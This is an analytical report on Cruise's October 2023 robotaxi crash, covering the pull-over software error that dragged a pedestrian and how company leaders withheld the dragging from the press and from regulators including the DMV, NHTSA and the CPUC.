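In an early explanation within Cruise, remote assistance played a much larger part. At 9:05 a.m. on 3 October, less than twelve hours after the crash, six Cruise employees met to prepare for a call with NHTSA. They expected to be asked why the car had stopped and then moved forward. Quinn Emanuel reports from the meeting notes that Wood proposed a technical answer, that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". On this account, a human judgement in Arizona had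 led to the pull-over.

In Exponent's account, the collision detection system recorded a side impact and the ADS selected the manoeuvre, with no such judgement involved. In both accounts a less serious collision leads to a pull-over, but they differ on where the assessment of seriousness came from.

The timing strongly supports Exponent's account. The car started moving again 1.83 seconds after first contact, and an adviser could hardly have received the video, watched it and classified the collision by then. When DMV officials asked at the 16 October meeting whether the car had decided to move forward on its own, Cruise said yes. The recall report also attributes the mistake to the ADS.

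The note has several possible explanations. Quinn Emanuel quotes only the note's description of the severity and the response, and makes the link to remote assistance in its own words. Wood may have been describing a severity level that the software had assigned and the advisers could see on their screens. He may also have misunderstood the sequence of events, since the team described its analysis that morning as preliminary. Or an adviser may have marked the collision as minor, but only once the car was moving. In that case, the label did not cause the pull-over, though it would be worrying evidence of how the scene looked to the advisers in Arizona.

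### What would have kept the car still

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software chose to pull over, rejected the place where the car had already stopped, and kept the car moving without an effective check for a person underneath. A change at any of these points could have prevented the drag or cut it short, but none would have prevented the first impact or stopped the front wheel from running over her.

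If the car had correctly identified the side of the impact, it would have made an emergency stop. This is better supported than the other possibilities because it follows directly from the root cause Exponent identified. Cruise also told NHTSA that a software update it developed afterwards would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The system might have avoided the mistake even without a better view of her. It already treated unidentified objects as people, as a precaution, but it does not seem to have been equally cautious about an uncertain location. When tracking was this poor, it could have assumed a frontal impact until it had evidence otherwise. This would have caused some unnecessary emergency stops after minor side impacts.

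A correct map would probably also have kept the car still. Cruise had criteria for allowable pull-over areas that the public copy does not disclose, and the car's position might have failed one of them. But Exponent identifies no other reason for the software to reject it.

A correct map would have prevented this dragging, but it would not have made the car's response to such collisions safe, because the protection depended on the car already being in the outermost lane. If the car had been one lane further left and had made the same mistake about the impact, a correct map would have shown that it was not in the outermost lane, giving it a reason to move right with the pedestrian underneath.

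Detecting a person under the car would have worked in any lane and with any map. The car moved off again 1.6 seconds after its front wheel ran over the pedestrian, which is a long time for a computer. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop. To keep the car from moving, the software would have had to recognise her legs, or at least keep a stable track of something caught under the car, and be designed to treat that as a reason not to move. The software did detect her legs briefly, but it did not establish a track or stop the car as a result.

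Detecting her after the restart would still have helped. Her leg was visible around the left rear wheel at 3.4 seconds, more than two seconds before the car entered the degraded state. The wheelspin at 3.8 seconds was another warning. It was weaker evidence on its own, since a wheel can also spin on a slippery road, but after a recent collision and with a pedestrian missing, the car's software should have given it much more weight.

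On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams discussed addressing this gap with a "hot fix", a rapid and targeted software change. It would have made the cars better at detecting pedestrians underneath them or outside the area very close to them.

The last possibility is a required human check. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote assistance before moving again. Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports him, since Exponent says an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

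Such a check was technically feasible, since Cruise's cars already waited for an adviser's authorisation when someone was in a front seat. Remote assistance connected within five seconds in this case, so the car might have stood in its lane for only about half a minute while someone looked at the video. The wait would be longer if the data connection failed, and the risk from other traffic would be greater on a busier road.

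A check would still have depended on how carefully the adviser inspected the scene. With the car stationary, an adviser would have had time to study the collision clip and the live cameras, and would very probably have realised that the pedestrian was underneath. But if someone in Arizona did regard this as a minor collision, they might have approved the pull-over after a quick look. A reliable procedure would have required the adviser to account for everyone near the car before letting it move.

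## What Cruise knew and told the press, 2 to 6 October

Cruise's remote assistance team had pictures and sound from the car within seconds, but more than six hours passed before an engineer told the wider company that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. By then Cruise had given reporters its account of the crash. It did not change that account after its leaders learned of the dragging.

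### What people at the scene saw

The first support contractors arrived within about 15 minutes. One took more than 100 photographs and videos, and told Quinn Emanuel that he had some understanding that the car had dragged the pedestrian. He had seen blood and pieces of skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. His wider shots showed a trail of blood along the car's path.

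He did not post the pictures to Slack, the messaging system where Cruise staff usually shared such pictures. He had instructions to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead, which he believed was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. That is a reasonable motive, but keeping the pictures off Slack meant that the people discussing the crash that night did not see the clearest evidence of the second movement. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, though its records do not show who looked at which files.

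The incident response team was slow to treat the crash as serious. At 9:49 p.m. it rated the crash "Sev-1", a level for minor collisions, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's timeline. Since 9:40, firefighters had been using heavy rescue tools to free the pedestrian. At 11:31 the team raised the rating to "Sev-0", the level for moderate to major injuries and deaths.

The team also opened an online "war room" made up of a video call and a Slack channel. It began with about 20 people, and the higher rating triggered pager alerts to as many as 200 more. Vogt, the chief executive, joined the channel at 11:55 and was on the call by midnight. Cruise had a written playbook for incidents of this size, but one employee said staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive".

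Apart from the contractor's pictures, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone at Cruise knew of the dragging on the night of 2 October. There is some doubt about this finding. Two people remembered talk of dragging on the war-room call but could not name the speakers. One of them put it before 4 a.m., so they may have been remembering the reaction to the engineer's message at 3:45. Two others remembered talk that evening or early the next morning of the car moving a second time, but the law firm set their accounts aside as unverified and contrary to the weight of the evidence. Nobody has shown that Cruise's leaders knew that night, but four other contractors who had been at the scene, and were among the people best placed to have told them, gave no interview.

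### How the first press line formed

The first news stories were unfair to Cruise, blaming its car and leaving out the Nissan, partly because the San Francisco Fire Department's statement mentioned only a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". Cruise knew within minutes that the Nissan had hit her first, because the car had sent a 14-second video showing this at 9:32 p.m.

So the company had a real grievance and could prove it, at a time when it wanted to expand in San Francisco. Staff in the war room soon focused almost entirely on the news coverage. Cruise later counted 165 news items and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, its largest spike for any incident. At 11:50 p.m. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, complained to Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president on his team, that Cruise was "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video". Raman replied that they were "under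 siege".

By 12:15 a.m. more than 140 people had been invited to a meeting about the crash and how to rebut the coverage. According to people who were there, Vogt wanted to release only the four seconds of video in which the Nissan hit the pedestrian, to avoid showing her "traumatic" and "disturbing" injuries. He also wanted to approve every video and statement himself. At 12:16 communications staff began drafting notes to give reporters "on background", which generally means that reporters can use the information without naming their source. In one note they wrote that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

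Cruise posted its press statement at 12:53 a.m., after heavy editing by Vogt and Aaron McLear, the vice-president for communications. The version quoted in CBS News' *Hit-and-run driver strikes pedestrian, who is then run over by robotaxi* describes the Nissan's impact and the Cruise car's braking, and includes the line "at the request of the police, the AV was kept in place". That was true after the car's final stop, but because the statement didn't mention the pull-over, it gave the impression that the car had stayed where it hit the pedestrian.

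On the available evidence, these were honest mistakes when Cruise's staff wrote them. The "complete stop" line accurately described the car's brief first stop, but any reader would take it to mean that the car had stayed still.

### The clips and who asked for them

Cruise had six versions of the video by the morning. The table combines Quinn Emanuel's descriptions with Luu's notes.

| Time | Length | What it shows | Where it came from |
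|---|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | 3 s | The moments just after the collision, with sound | The car sent it to remote assistance |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14 s | The Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, but not the dragging | The car sent it |
| 10:04 p.m. | 21 s | A slowed version of the 14-second video (the Media Video) | Cruise made it for reporters |
| 1:06 a.m. | 4 s | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian, from one camera | Vogt cut it |
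| 3:21 a.m. | 12 s | The pedestrian landing in front of the Cruise car, ending before it hits her | Wood made it at Raman's request |
| 6:28 a.m. | 45 s | The whole sequence, including the dragging (the Full Video) | Cruise took it from the car's stored data |

The first clip may have included the start of the drag. If its three seconds ran from first contact, the car began to move again more than one second before the clip ended. But the recording was low-resolution, and a viewer who did not know what to look for could easily have missed the movement.

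Vogt sent his four-second cut to Estrada and to Bleich, the chief legal officer. Estrada agreed that it should be the main video if Cruise released one. He wanted officials to see it first, to "establish clear fault of human driver", and then see the wider view. At 1:12 a.m. Raman asked Wood, the systems integrity director, for a version for policymakers that ended when the pedestrian landed in front of the car. But she and Eric Danko, who handled federal affairs, also argued for showing officials the 14-second video, the fullest one they had. There is no evidence that Cruise showed officials either shortened version.

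All these requests came before the first known message about the dragging. They show that Cruise's leaders wanted attention on the Nissan, but not that they planned to conceal the second movement.

The Full Video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise knew, because the company's system sent a notice only when it had finished processing all of the car's data, at 6:28. An alert at 2:14 would have come too late for the press statement, but it would have given Cruise's leaders four more hours to correct the statement before the working day began.

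### The message at 3:45 a.m.

Wood lived in the Eastern time zone and was just waking up at 3:01 a.m. San Francisco time. He finished the 12-second clip twenty minutes later. At 3:45 he wrote in the war-room channel that the car had stopped almost next to the adjacent vehicle but then "drives forward another 1-2 car lengths". A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. Wood answered, "I believe so". The channel had 77 members then, but it is uncertain how many were awake to read the exchange.

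Cruise's crisis management team met at 6:00 with more than 100 people on the call. At 6:17 an engineer who had joined late asked Wood whether anyone had brought up the car's movement. "Not yet. I will raise," he replied. At 6:25 Gil West, the chief operating officer, wrote to six other senior leaders, including Vogt, that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths before remote assistance connected.

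Luu's transcription of West's message does not mention that the pedestrian was under the Cruise car. Vogt did not ask about her in his reply. He suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful". Cruise published a simulation of this kind on 24 October.

West's wording is also consistent with the software having judged the collision to be minor. He wrote "low collision" and placed the movement before the connection to Arizona. In Luu's fuller transcript of the notes from the 9:05 meeting, Wood likewise calls the movement "a collision response" and does not mention remote assistance.

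The senior leadership team met at 6:45. One attendee told Quinn Emanuel that the "SLT was aware" of the dragging, and another remembered "a whole discussion about the facts". This is the earliest discussion of the dragging among Cruise's top leaders that the evidence clearly shows. At 6:56 an engineer posted a summary of the crisis meeting in the war room, putting the dragging distance at about seven metres (23 feet). He also warned that an outsider could work out the car's movement by comparing Cruise's footage with a social media video of its final position.

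Some senior people said they still did not know about the dragging. Raman is on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting, but she said she first noticed the second movement later that morning, while showing the video to an adviser to the mayor. Bleich said he learned of the dragging around noon. Both stood to benefit from having learned late. But people can easily miss a point on a call with more than 100 participants, so an attendance list is weak evidence of what any one person knew.

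The engineering and safety teams spent the morning reconstructing the car's movements. Shortly after noon they showed the crisis team a graph of the car's first stop, second movement and final stop. At 12:40 p.m. they showed the same graph to the senior leaders and told them the car had moved forward and dragged the pedestrian.

### The decision not to correct the record

At the 6:45 meeting, Vogt, McLear and others discussed whether to add the second movement to what Cruise had told the public. They decided to leave the statement unchanged and not to show reporters the Full Video. According to one participant, they thought they "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". McLear wanted to avoid another round of coverage, and thought the dragging was irrelevant to the point that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. He later wrote that Cruise had shared everything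 with its regulators and investigators, but had "no obligation to share anything with the press". One employee wrote to a colleague that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise described to the press how the crash ended and left the public with a false account by not correcting it. McLear's argument could justify silence, since companies do not have to volunteer every fact to reporters, but Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that McLear ignored what Cruise had already told the press. Luu considers Cruise's general conduct normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large firms.

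Cruise left an old statement in place, and its communications staff also gave reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon of 3 October. Outlets including CNBC, ABC News, Engadget and The Register published versions of it. Senior members of the communications team knew by then that the car had moved again. This is the most serious part of Cruise's dealings with the press, because staff were repeating a claim that colleagues on their own team knew to be misleading.

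They also kept showing the Media Video to news outlets, including CBS News, SFGate and KRON4. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023), reporters could watch it on a shared screen but could not publish it, and the newspaper declined to view it on those terms. Cruise told CNN that it was not releasing the video because of the police investigation. The restriction prevented anyone outside Cruise from studying the clip closely or comparing it with other footage.

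The clip leaves out the dragging in every account, but the accounts differ on where it ended. Quinn Emanuel says in one passage that it ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and in another that it ended at the point of impact. Rose, Miracle and Kopp, who saw the clip, wrote in CNN's *A woman was found trapped under a driverless car* that the car braked and then "stopped on top of her". They could not tell whether the front tyres had run over her. ABC News' *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle* (2023) describes the footage only up to her landing in the car's path, and attributes the complete stop to Cruise. The CNN reporters may have seen the first stop, or mistaken a frozen last frame for a stop.

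Smith concludes that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. He adds that the law firm did not expressly implicate Vogt in the decision not to correct the record. That reading is generous to Vogt, because the firm names him among those who discussed changing the statement. According to Luu's notes on the firm's timeline, Vogt and McLear decided together not to change it.

The "complete stop" line stayed in Cruise's notes for reporters until 13 October. A communications employee who was about to use it again checked with the legal department, and a lawyer answered, "I don't think we can say this."

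### Keeping the fleet on the road

At the 12:40 p.m. meeting on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until the "hot fix" for detecting people under the car was ready. Vogt and West decided against it. They thought the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

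This had some merit. By Cruise's count, it was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving, and a second crash with the same sequence was unlikely in the few days or weeks that a fix might take. But one injury is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. One event in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one in about 0.9 million miles and one in about 200 million.

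Vogt's argument was also about how rarely a person lands in front of the car in this way, while the engineers were asking what the car would do next. The rest of the fleet had the same pull-over programming, so another dragging could have happened if a collision left a person under a Cruise car and the software misjudged it in the same way.

That evening the crisis team's leaders learned that the war room was closing. Some employees were uneasy that no more crisis meetings were planned after the worst crash in Cruise's history. They proposed that a smaller group from communications, engineering and regulatory affairs keep meeting. Bleich supported the idea, but nobody set the group up. Such a group might have caught the "complete stop" line well before 13 October.

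### The Forbes article

On the morning of 5 October, a Forbes reporter wrote to Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had told him the car dragged the victim "an additional 20 or more feet". The reporter asked to see the video in person to check Peskin's account against Cruise's claim that the car had stopped immediately. Peskin's source is not on record, but the city's police, fire and transport officials had seen the Full Video on the afternoon of 3 October.

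A reporter to whom Cruise had given the false line now asked the company directly about the dragging. Cruise staff discussed whether to update their account and again decided against giving details that might start a new round of coverage. They revised their response to the press to say that Cruise was no longer sharing video and had nothing to add to its original statement.

Forbes published "Cruise Robotaxi Dragged Woman 20 Feet in Recent Accident, Local Politician Says" at 10:31 a.m. on 6 October, more than three days after Wood's message. It appears to have been the first public report of the dragging. Cruise had not confirmed the claim, so it depended on Peskin's account, and it did not become widely known. Three weeks later the Los Angeles Times credited the DMV with revealing the dragging.

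## What regulators were shown and told

Cruise briefed five groups of officials on 3 October but discussed the dragging only with the last group. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about it before the first briefing.

The table is based on the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise included in its CPUC filing. The law firm did not interview any officials, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on Cruise's notes, messages and staff.

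| Start | Officials | From Cruise | Video | The second movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Alexandra Sweet, the mayor's transport adviser | Raman and Wood | Full Video, twice, with connection trouble | Cruise did not raise it and Sweet did not ask |
| 10:30 a.m. | Six from NHTSA | Six, including Wood and the lawyers Alicia Fenrick and Andrew Rubenstein | Full Video, two or three attempts, none of them clear and complete | Cruise did not raise it and nobody asked |
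| 11:30 a.m. | Nine from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol | Eight, including Bleich, Estrada, Raman, Fenrick, Wood and Jose Alvarado of government affairs | Disputed | Cruise did not explain it and nobody asked |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst | Alvarado, by phone | None; the two disagree on whether he offered one | Alvarado did not mention it |
| 3:30 p.m. | Four from the city's transport, police and fire departments | Four, including Wood | Full Video, as many as six times, without trouble | Officials noticed it and asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

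### The plan to let the video speak

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash. By 12:24 a.m., its government affairs staff had drafted a short text that ended with the car hitting the pedestrian, because they did not yet know that the car had moved again. Later that morning, they followed Cruise's usual routine for briefings. One employee outlined the crash, Wood played the video, and the team waited for questions.

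Staff summed up this approach to Quinn Emanuel as "the video speaks for itself". In the notes for the NHTSA call, Wood was to use that phrase if officials asked why the car had not braked in anticipation. Anyone watching could answer that question, because they could see that the pedestrian had already left the car's lane. The second movement was much harder to understand from the Full Video, which had no sound, showed the dragging in only one of its nine camera panes, and did not show why the car moved.

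At the 9:05 a.m. meeting to prepare for NHTSA, Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. The team planned for Wood to say that the impact had triggered a collision detection and that the car was designed to pull over out of its lane. The notes Luu transcribed include advice not to call the impact a "minor collision", although Wood had just told his colleagues that the system had detected one. Fenrick was to tell NHTSA, "We have not identified a fault in AV response."

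The team also discussed where to end the video and chose the Full Video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". This is good evidence that they did not plan to conceal the dragging from NHTSA, since no other recording clearly showed it. But they had an explanation ready for the biggest issue and planned to give it only if someone asked.

When Cruise offered NHTSA a briefing at 7:25 a.m., the agency replied with a list of topics, including the car's "vehicle control dynamics" both before the incident and "following impact". It also asked whether the software or remote assistance could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. A full answer about the car's movement after impact would have included the 20 feet it travelled with her underneath.

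### Two calls on a bad connection

Cruise showed the video to the mayor's adviser, Sweet, first. Quinn Emanuel gives the time as 9:05 in one place and 10:05 in another, but the later time is more likely because Wood was preparing for NHTSA at 9:05. According to Raman, she and Sweet both noticed the second movement as they watched. Raman did not ask Wood about it afterwards because she had other calls. Wood already knew the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, but he did not mention it.

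On the NHTSA call, the video kept freezing or going black or white because Wood's home computer had connection problems. At least two attendees also remembered him stopping it after the impact to take questions and never restarting it. They thought he had got caught up in answering.

Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer on the call, wrote to a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again after initial brake". He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete video. The connection trouble explains why the agency did not see the dragging, but not why nobody on the call described it. The team later marked its prepared question about the vehicle's movement "[Not discussed]".

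During discussion of the first responders' instruction to keep the car still, someone made the omission worse by saying that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Some attendees attributed the remark to Wood, while another attributed it to a NHTSA official and said Wood agreed. In context, it was probably about the rescue, but officials who had not seen the second movement could easily have concluded that the car had never moved with her under it. Fenrick was worried enough on 23 October to write that Bleich needed to know about the comment.

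Cruise uploaded the Full Video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m., two hours and forty minutes after the call. Danko, who handled federal affairs, later defended Cruise's dealings with the agency, saying its officials could have asked questions during the meeting or after they had the video. The upload gave NHTSA the evidence the same day, but officials had to discover for themselves what Cruise's own lawyer considered the biggest issue.

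### The DMV briefing

Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, was already due at Cruise's offices that day to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. At 8:28 a.m., Estrada emailed him a summary of the crash that did not mention the second movement. Wood had described that movement almost five hours earlier in a Slack channel Estrada belonged to, but nobody has shown that Estrada had read the message. He also does not seem to have attended either of the early meetings where colleagues discussed the movement.

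Cruise prepared less carefully for the DMV than for NHTSA. The team drafted answers to 11 likely questions, but it did not discuss the pull-over or the dragging, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's timeline. Fenrick and Wood, who were both involved, had talked about it two hours earlier. Bleich and Estrada, the most senior people due to meet Gordon, did not attend the preparation.

According to Alvarado's notes from the briefing, Wood showed the video "a couple times", and a DMV deputy director asked to see it again to understand what the pedestrian was doing. Wood and Raman recalled Wood saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", but Alvarado's notes do not mention this. Quinn Emanuel thinks anyone familiar with the term would have understood that the car had tried to pull over. That is too generous to Cruise, because its cars could also reach this condition by stopping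 in their lane. Either way, the officials could not have learned from the term that someone was under the car.

At 12:13 p.m., just after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to Raman that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". She had been on both the NHTSA and DMV calls, and her message shows she knew at the time that the approach had failed.

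Others reportedly felt relieved. One employee who was not in the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague who was there had said, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". A second interviewee had heard from the same source that the attendee said something like "phew, DMV didn't notice" and "we dodged a bullet". In a text message on 17 November, another employee claimed to have heard an attendee say they were lucky the DMV had missed the dragging, but he later admitted he had not heard it directly.

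These remarks are mostly second-hand. Even if they are accurate, relief after a meeting does not prove that anyone planned to hide the dragging during it. Fenrick's message expresses concern, and it is stronger evidence because she wrote it within minutes. But none of these employees, worried or relieved, called the DMV back, even after Cruise's engineers presented their full analysis of the movement at 12:05 p.m.

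### The briefing where the video worked

Cruise held no preparatory meeting before it met the city's transport, police and fire officials. Some senior government affairs staff did not want to show video to the transport agency because they saw it as an adversary that might leak it to the press. Estrada complained that one of the agency's officials was "only capable of looking for fault on us". Colleagues who favoured showing the Full Video prevailed, although they had not yet watched it and did not know that it showed the dragging.

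This time the video played properly. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked for a replay. Another official asked whether they were really watching the car move while the woman was under it. Cruise said yes, and Wood explained that the car had been trying to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition.

Two of the four Cruise attendees were seeing the Full Video for the first time. One told Quinn Emanuel that the movement was "very obvious" and remembered thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". The other compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning". Colleagues who had already briefed other agencies that day had not warned them.

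Cruise employees pointed to this briefing as evidence of good faith, and Quinn Emanuel gave it weight. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) rejects that interpretation. Its objection is largely right. The officials found the second movement themselves, and half of Cruise's team could hardly have intended to disclose something they did not know about. The meeting still counts against a coordinated cover-up, because a company running one would not have shown its most damaging recording six times to an agency it expected to leak.

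### The DMV asks again

On 10 October the DMV wrote to Cruise requesting video from nine cameras, running from 60 seconds before the car touched the pedestrian until police told remote assistance to disable the car. The deadline was midnight, and according to Luu's notes the request arrived at 4 p.m. Cruise offered to show a video on a shared screen but did not send one. The next day, at a meeting on another subject, Cruise "did not commit to anything", in one employee's words. The DMV then sent a link for uploading the video, and Cruise asked to present it first.

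On 13 October Wood showed the DMV and the Highway Patrol a nine-minute video in two parts. It covered much more time than the Full Video, but from only six cameras. It left out the low front views that most clearly showed the impact and the pull-over, and the pedestrian's legs were visible from only one side. Cruise staff had discussed technical problems that kept them from producing a longer nine-camera version, so the choice may have been innocent. A DMV official immediately objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" Another official thought Cruise had skipped part of the sequence. Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m. that day, ten days after it had sent the same recording to NHTSA.

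The dispute emerged on 16 October, at a meeting that Cruise and the DMV had arranged to discuss other matters. DMV and Highway Patrol officials said that none of them remembered seeing the Full Video on 3 October. One said that Cruise had "misled" them. A Highway Patrol official said that the company had an "affirmative duty" to give them information even if they did not ask for it.

Alvarado and Raman tried to repair the damage by phone that evening. Alvarado reported that a DMV official believed Cruise had shown the same video but complained that Cruise had not gone over the ending in detail. A Highway Patrol official told Raman that the officials felt "punked". Raman thought afterward that she had "rehabilitated the dynamic".

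She was wrong, and on 23 October a political consultant working for Cruise told her, citing someone in the Governor's Office, that the DMV was "pissed" and considering revoking the permit. Estrada phoned Gordon, who, by Estrada's account, said either that the DMV had not seen the video or that Cruise should have pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit the next morning.

### Which video did the DMV see on 3 October?

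The DMV said in its suspension order that the footage "ended with the AV's initial stop following the hard-braking maneuver", and that it learned of the AV's later movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel writes in one passage that all but one of the Cruise attendees said Wood had played the Full Video. The one who disagreed shared the DMV's recollection. In another passage, Quinn Emanuel writes that some attendees could not recall which video was played.

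Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer, but the results were inconclusive. Wood had the Full Video and other versions at the time of the DMV briefing, and he shared his screen for over 20 minutes. He pointed out that the Full Video was the only file in his Windows Media Player history, but he could not remember whether he had used that program or a web browser in the briefing. The history is also weak evidence because he played the Full Video in other briefings that day.

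Wood's message to Raman at noon on 3 October, apologising for "the bandwidth issues", is better evidence for Cruise because he wrote it long before anyone disputed what the DMV had seen. An hour earlier, he had also tried to play the Full Video for NHTSA, and he had no obvious reason to switch to a shorter one.

The agenda for the DMV meeting linked to the 12-second clip, but that clip ended before the car hit the pedestrian, so it could not have shown the first stop that the DMV described. The 14-second video might match the DMV's account if it ran as far as that stop. Quinn Emanuel finds no sign that Cruise showed the 4-second or 12-second versions, but does not address the 14-second one when it discusses this dispute.

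It is hard to believe that the officials saw the whole Full Video clearly and missed the movement. City officials noticed it that afternoon, as did Cruise employees who did not know to expect it. Some Cruise attendees suggested that the DMV officials were too shocked to keep watching. That could be true of one or two people, but it is unlikely to be true of all nine, especially since one of them had asked for a replay. Bleich, who was in the room with Gordon, said that he watched the officials more than the screen and left still unaware of the dragging.

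Most likely, Wood opened the Full Video and the picture froze or went blank around the first stop. Quinn Emanuel reached a similar conclusion. If so, the DMV correctly described what it saw, and most of the Cruise attendees were right about which file Wood had chosen. The trouble was at Wood's end, so his colleagues probably saw the same broken picture as the officials. Those who already knew how the recording ended may have remembered seeing more of it than they did.

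### What Cruise told the CPUC

Alvarado texted Kong at 12:46 a.m. on 3 October that there had been an incident, and called her at about 12:30 p.m. Kong stated in her sworn declaration that he said the car had "immediately stopped" after the collision and contacted remote assistance. She said that he did not mention the pull-over or offer any video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to play the Full Video and warned her that it was difficult to watch, and that she declined. He recalled that she mainly asked whether the car had been carrying a passenger.

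The evidence does not settle whether Alvarado or Kong is right. Two internal messages, both sent before the CPUC publicly contradicted Cruise, support Alvarado. On 10 October Raman wrote that Cruise had offered the video to the CPUC but had not shown it, and on 24 October Alvarado told her the same thing. But neither message was sent on the day of the call. Raman was not on the call, and by 24 October she no longer remembered whether Cruise had shared the video. Kong made her statement under penalty of perjury, though five weeks after the event.

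Her claim that Alvarado said the car "immediately stopped" is more serious than the argument over the offer, because it would mean he gave a regulator a false description. Quinn Emanuel says only that he followed the approved talking points and did not mention the second movement. Half an hour earlier he had attended the DMV meeting, where, by most Cruise accounts, Wood played the Full Video more than once. If Wood did, Alvarado either saw the car move again and left it out, or did not see it, which would be another sign that the video had not played properly.

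The CPUC's enforcement branch requested information and video on 5 October, with a deadline of 19 October. The analyst who issued the request swore in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023) that Cruise had never offered her the video on its own initiative. Her account is consistent with that of Alvarado, who claimed only to have offered it to Kong.

Cruise replied on the last permitted day, as it usually did. By then the DMV had told Kong that it was looking for a longer video. At a monthly meeting on 18 October, she asked Cruise whether there was any more relevant information. Alvarado told her that the video was coming and again did not mention the dragging. Two days earlier, officials had told Cruise that the same omission had misled the DMV.

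In its written answer of 19 October, Cruise told the CPUC that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane". It did not say that the pedestrian was under the car, though the Full Video sent with the answer showed this. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) counts 15 days without a full account from Cruise.

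The ruling relies partly on a requirement that companies send the CPUC every report they must file under DMV regulations. But Cruise had decided that the DMV's crash form with a written narrative applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. The form Cruise did file with the DMV covered only insurance. If Cruise read the DMV's rule correctly, California did not require it to describe the crash in writing, and the state's regulators depended heavily on the briefings.

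At 10:49 a.m. on 24 October, Cruise published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with the CPUC and other regulators, "including the full video". At 9:51 that morning, Raman had asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the CPUC, and he had answered, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer."

### Three written reports to NHTSA

The written reports, which later led to a federal criminal case, leave less room for dispute. NHTSA's Standing General Order required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports on the crash.

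A paralegal drafted the 1-Day Report. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 October he sent the draft to Rubenstein, who supervised him, and to Fenrick and Erik Moser, a communications director, who both had to approve it. He described the Nissan throwing the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, which then "made contact" with her. He did not write that she ended up underneath it. Reviewers changed "launching" to "deflecting", added that she had passed "completely" through the car's lane, and removed a line about the car being undamaged. Fenrick and Moser approved the report, and the paralegal filed it at 2:37 p.m.

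The paralegal said he did not know about the dragging, but Fenrick and Rubenstein did. That morning Fenrick had called the car's movement the biggest issue, and Rubenstein had noted that NHTSA's video cut out before it. Some Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel they thought the narrative had to cover only the collision. This is a weak defence, because the order expressly asked for post-crash details. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on holiday at the time, agreed that the report should have included the dragging.

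After the suspension, a Cruise employee asked why the company had left the pull-over out of its report to NHTSA. Rubenstein drafted a reply saying that the report was only meant to notify the agency of a crash, and that Cruise had shown it the full video beforehand. His message of 3 October contradicts the claim about the video. Fenrick approved the draft, but Bleich did not use it when he answered staff on 30 October.

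The paralegal had authority to decide alone whether the 10-Day Report needed any updates. He asked three colleagues on Slack whether there was any news about the incident, especially the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no", referring only to the pedestrian's condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and filed the report on 10 October. It stated that there were "no updates" and repeated the first narrative. Forbes had published the claim about the dragging four days earlier. There is no evidence that any lawyer read the report before he sent it.

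NHTSA already knew about the car's second movement because its staff had watched the uploaded video. On 12 October an official told Cruise that the agency intended to investigate how its cars responded to pedestrians. According to the Cruise employee who took the call, the official also said the company had been "quite upfront". The next day Cruise staff met the official and complained that an investigation was unjustified. Their talking points called such investigations "punitive" and "reputationally harmful". The official replied that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement on 3 October and that NHTSA had learned of it only from the video. One attendee's notes record that many at the agency were concerned "that you didn't stay stopped".

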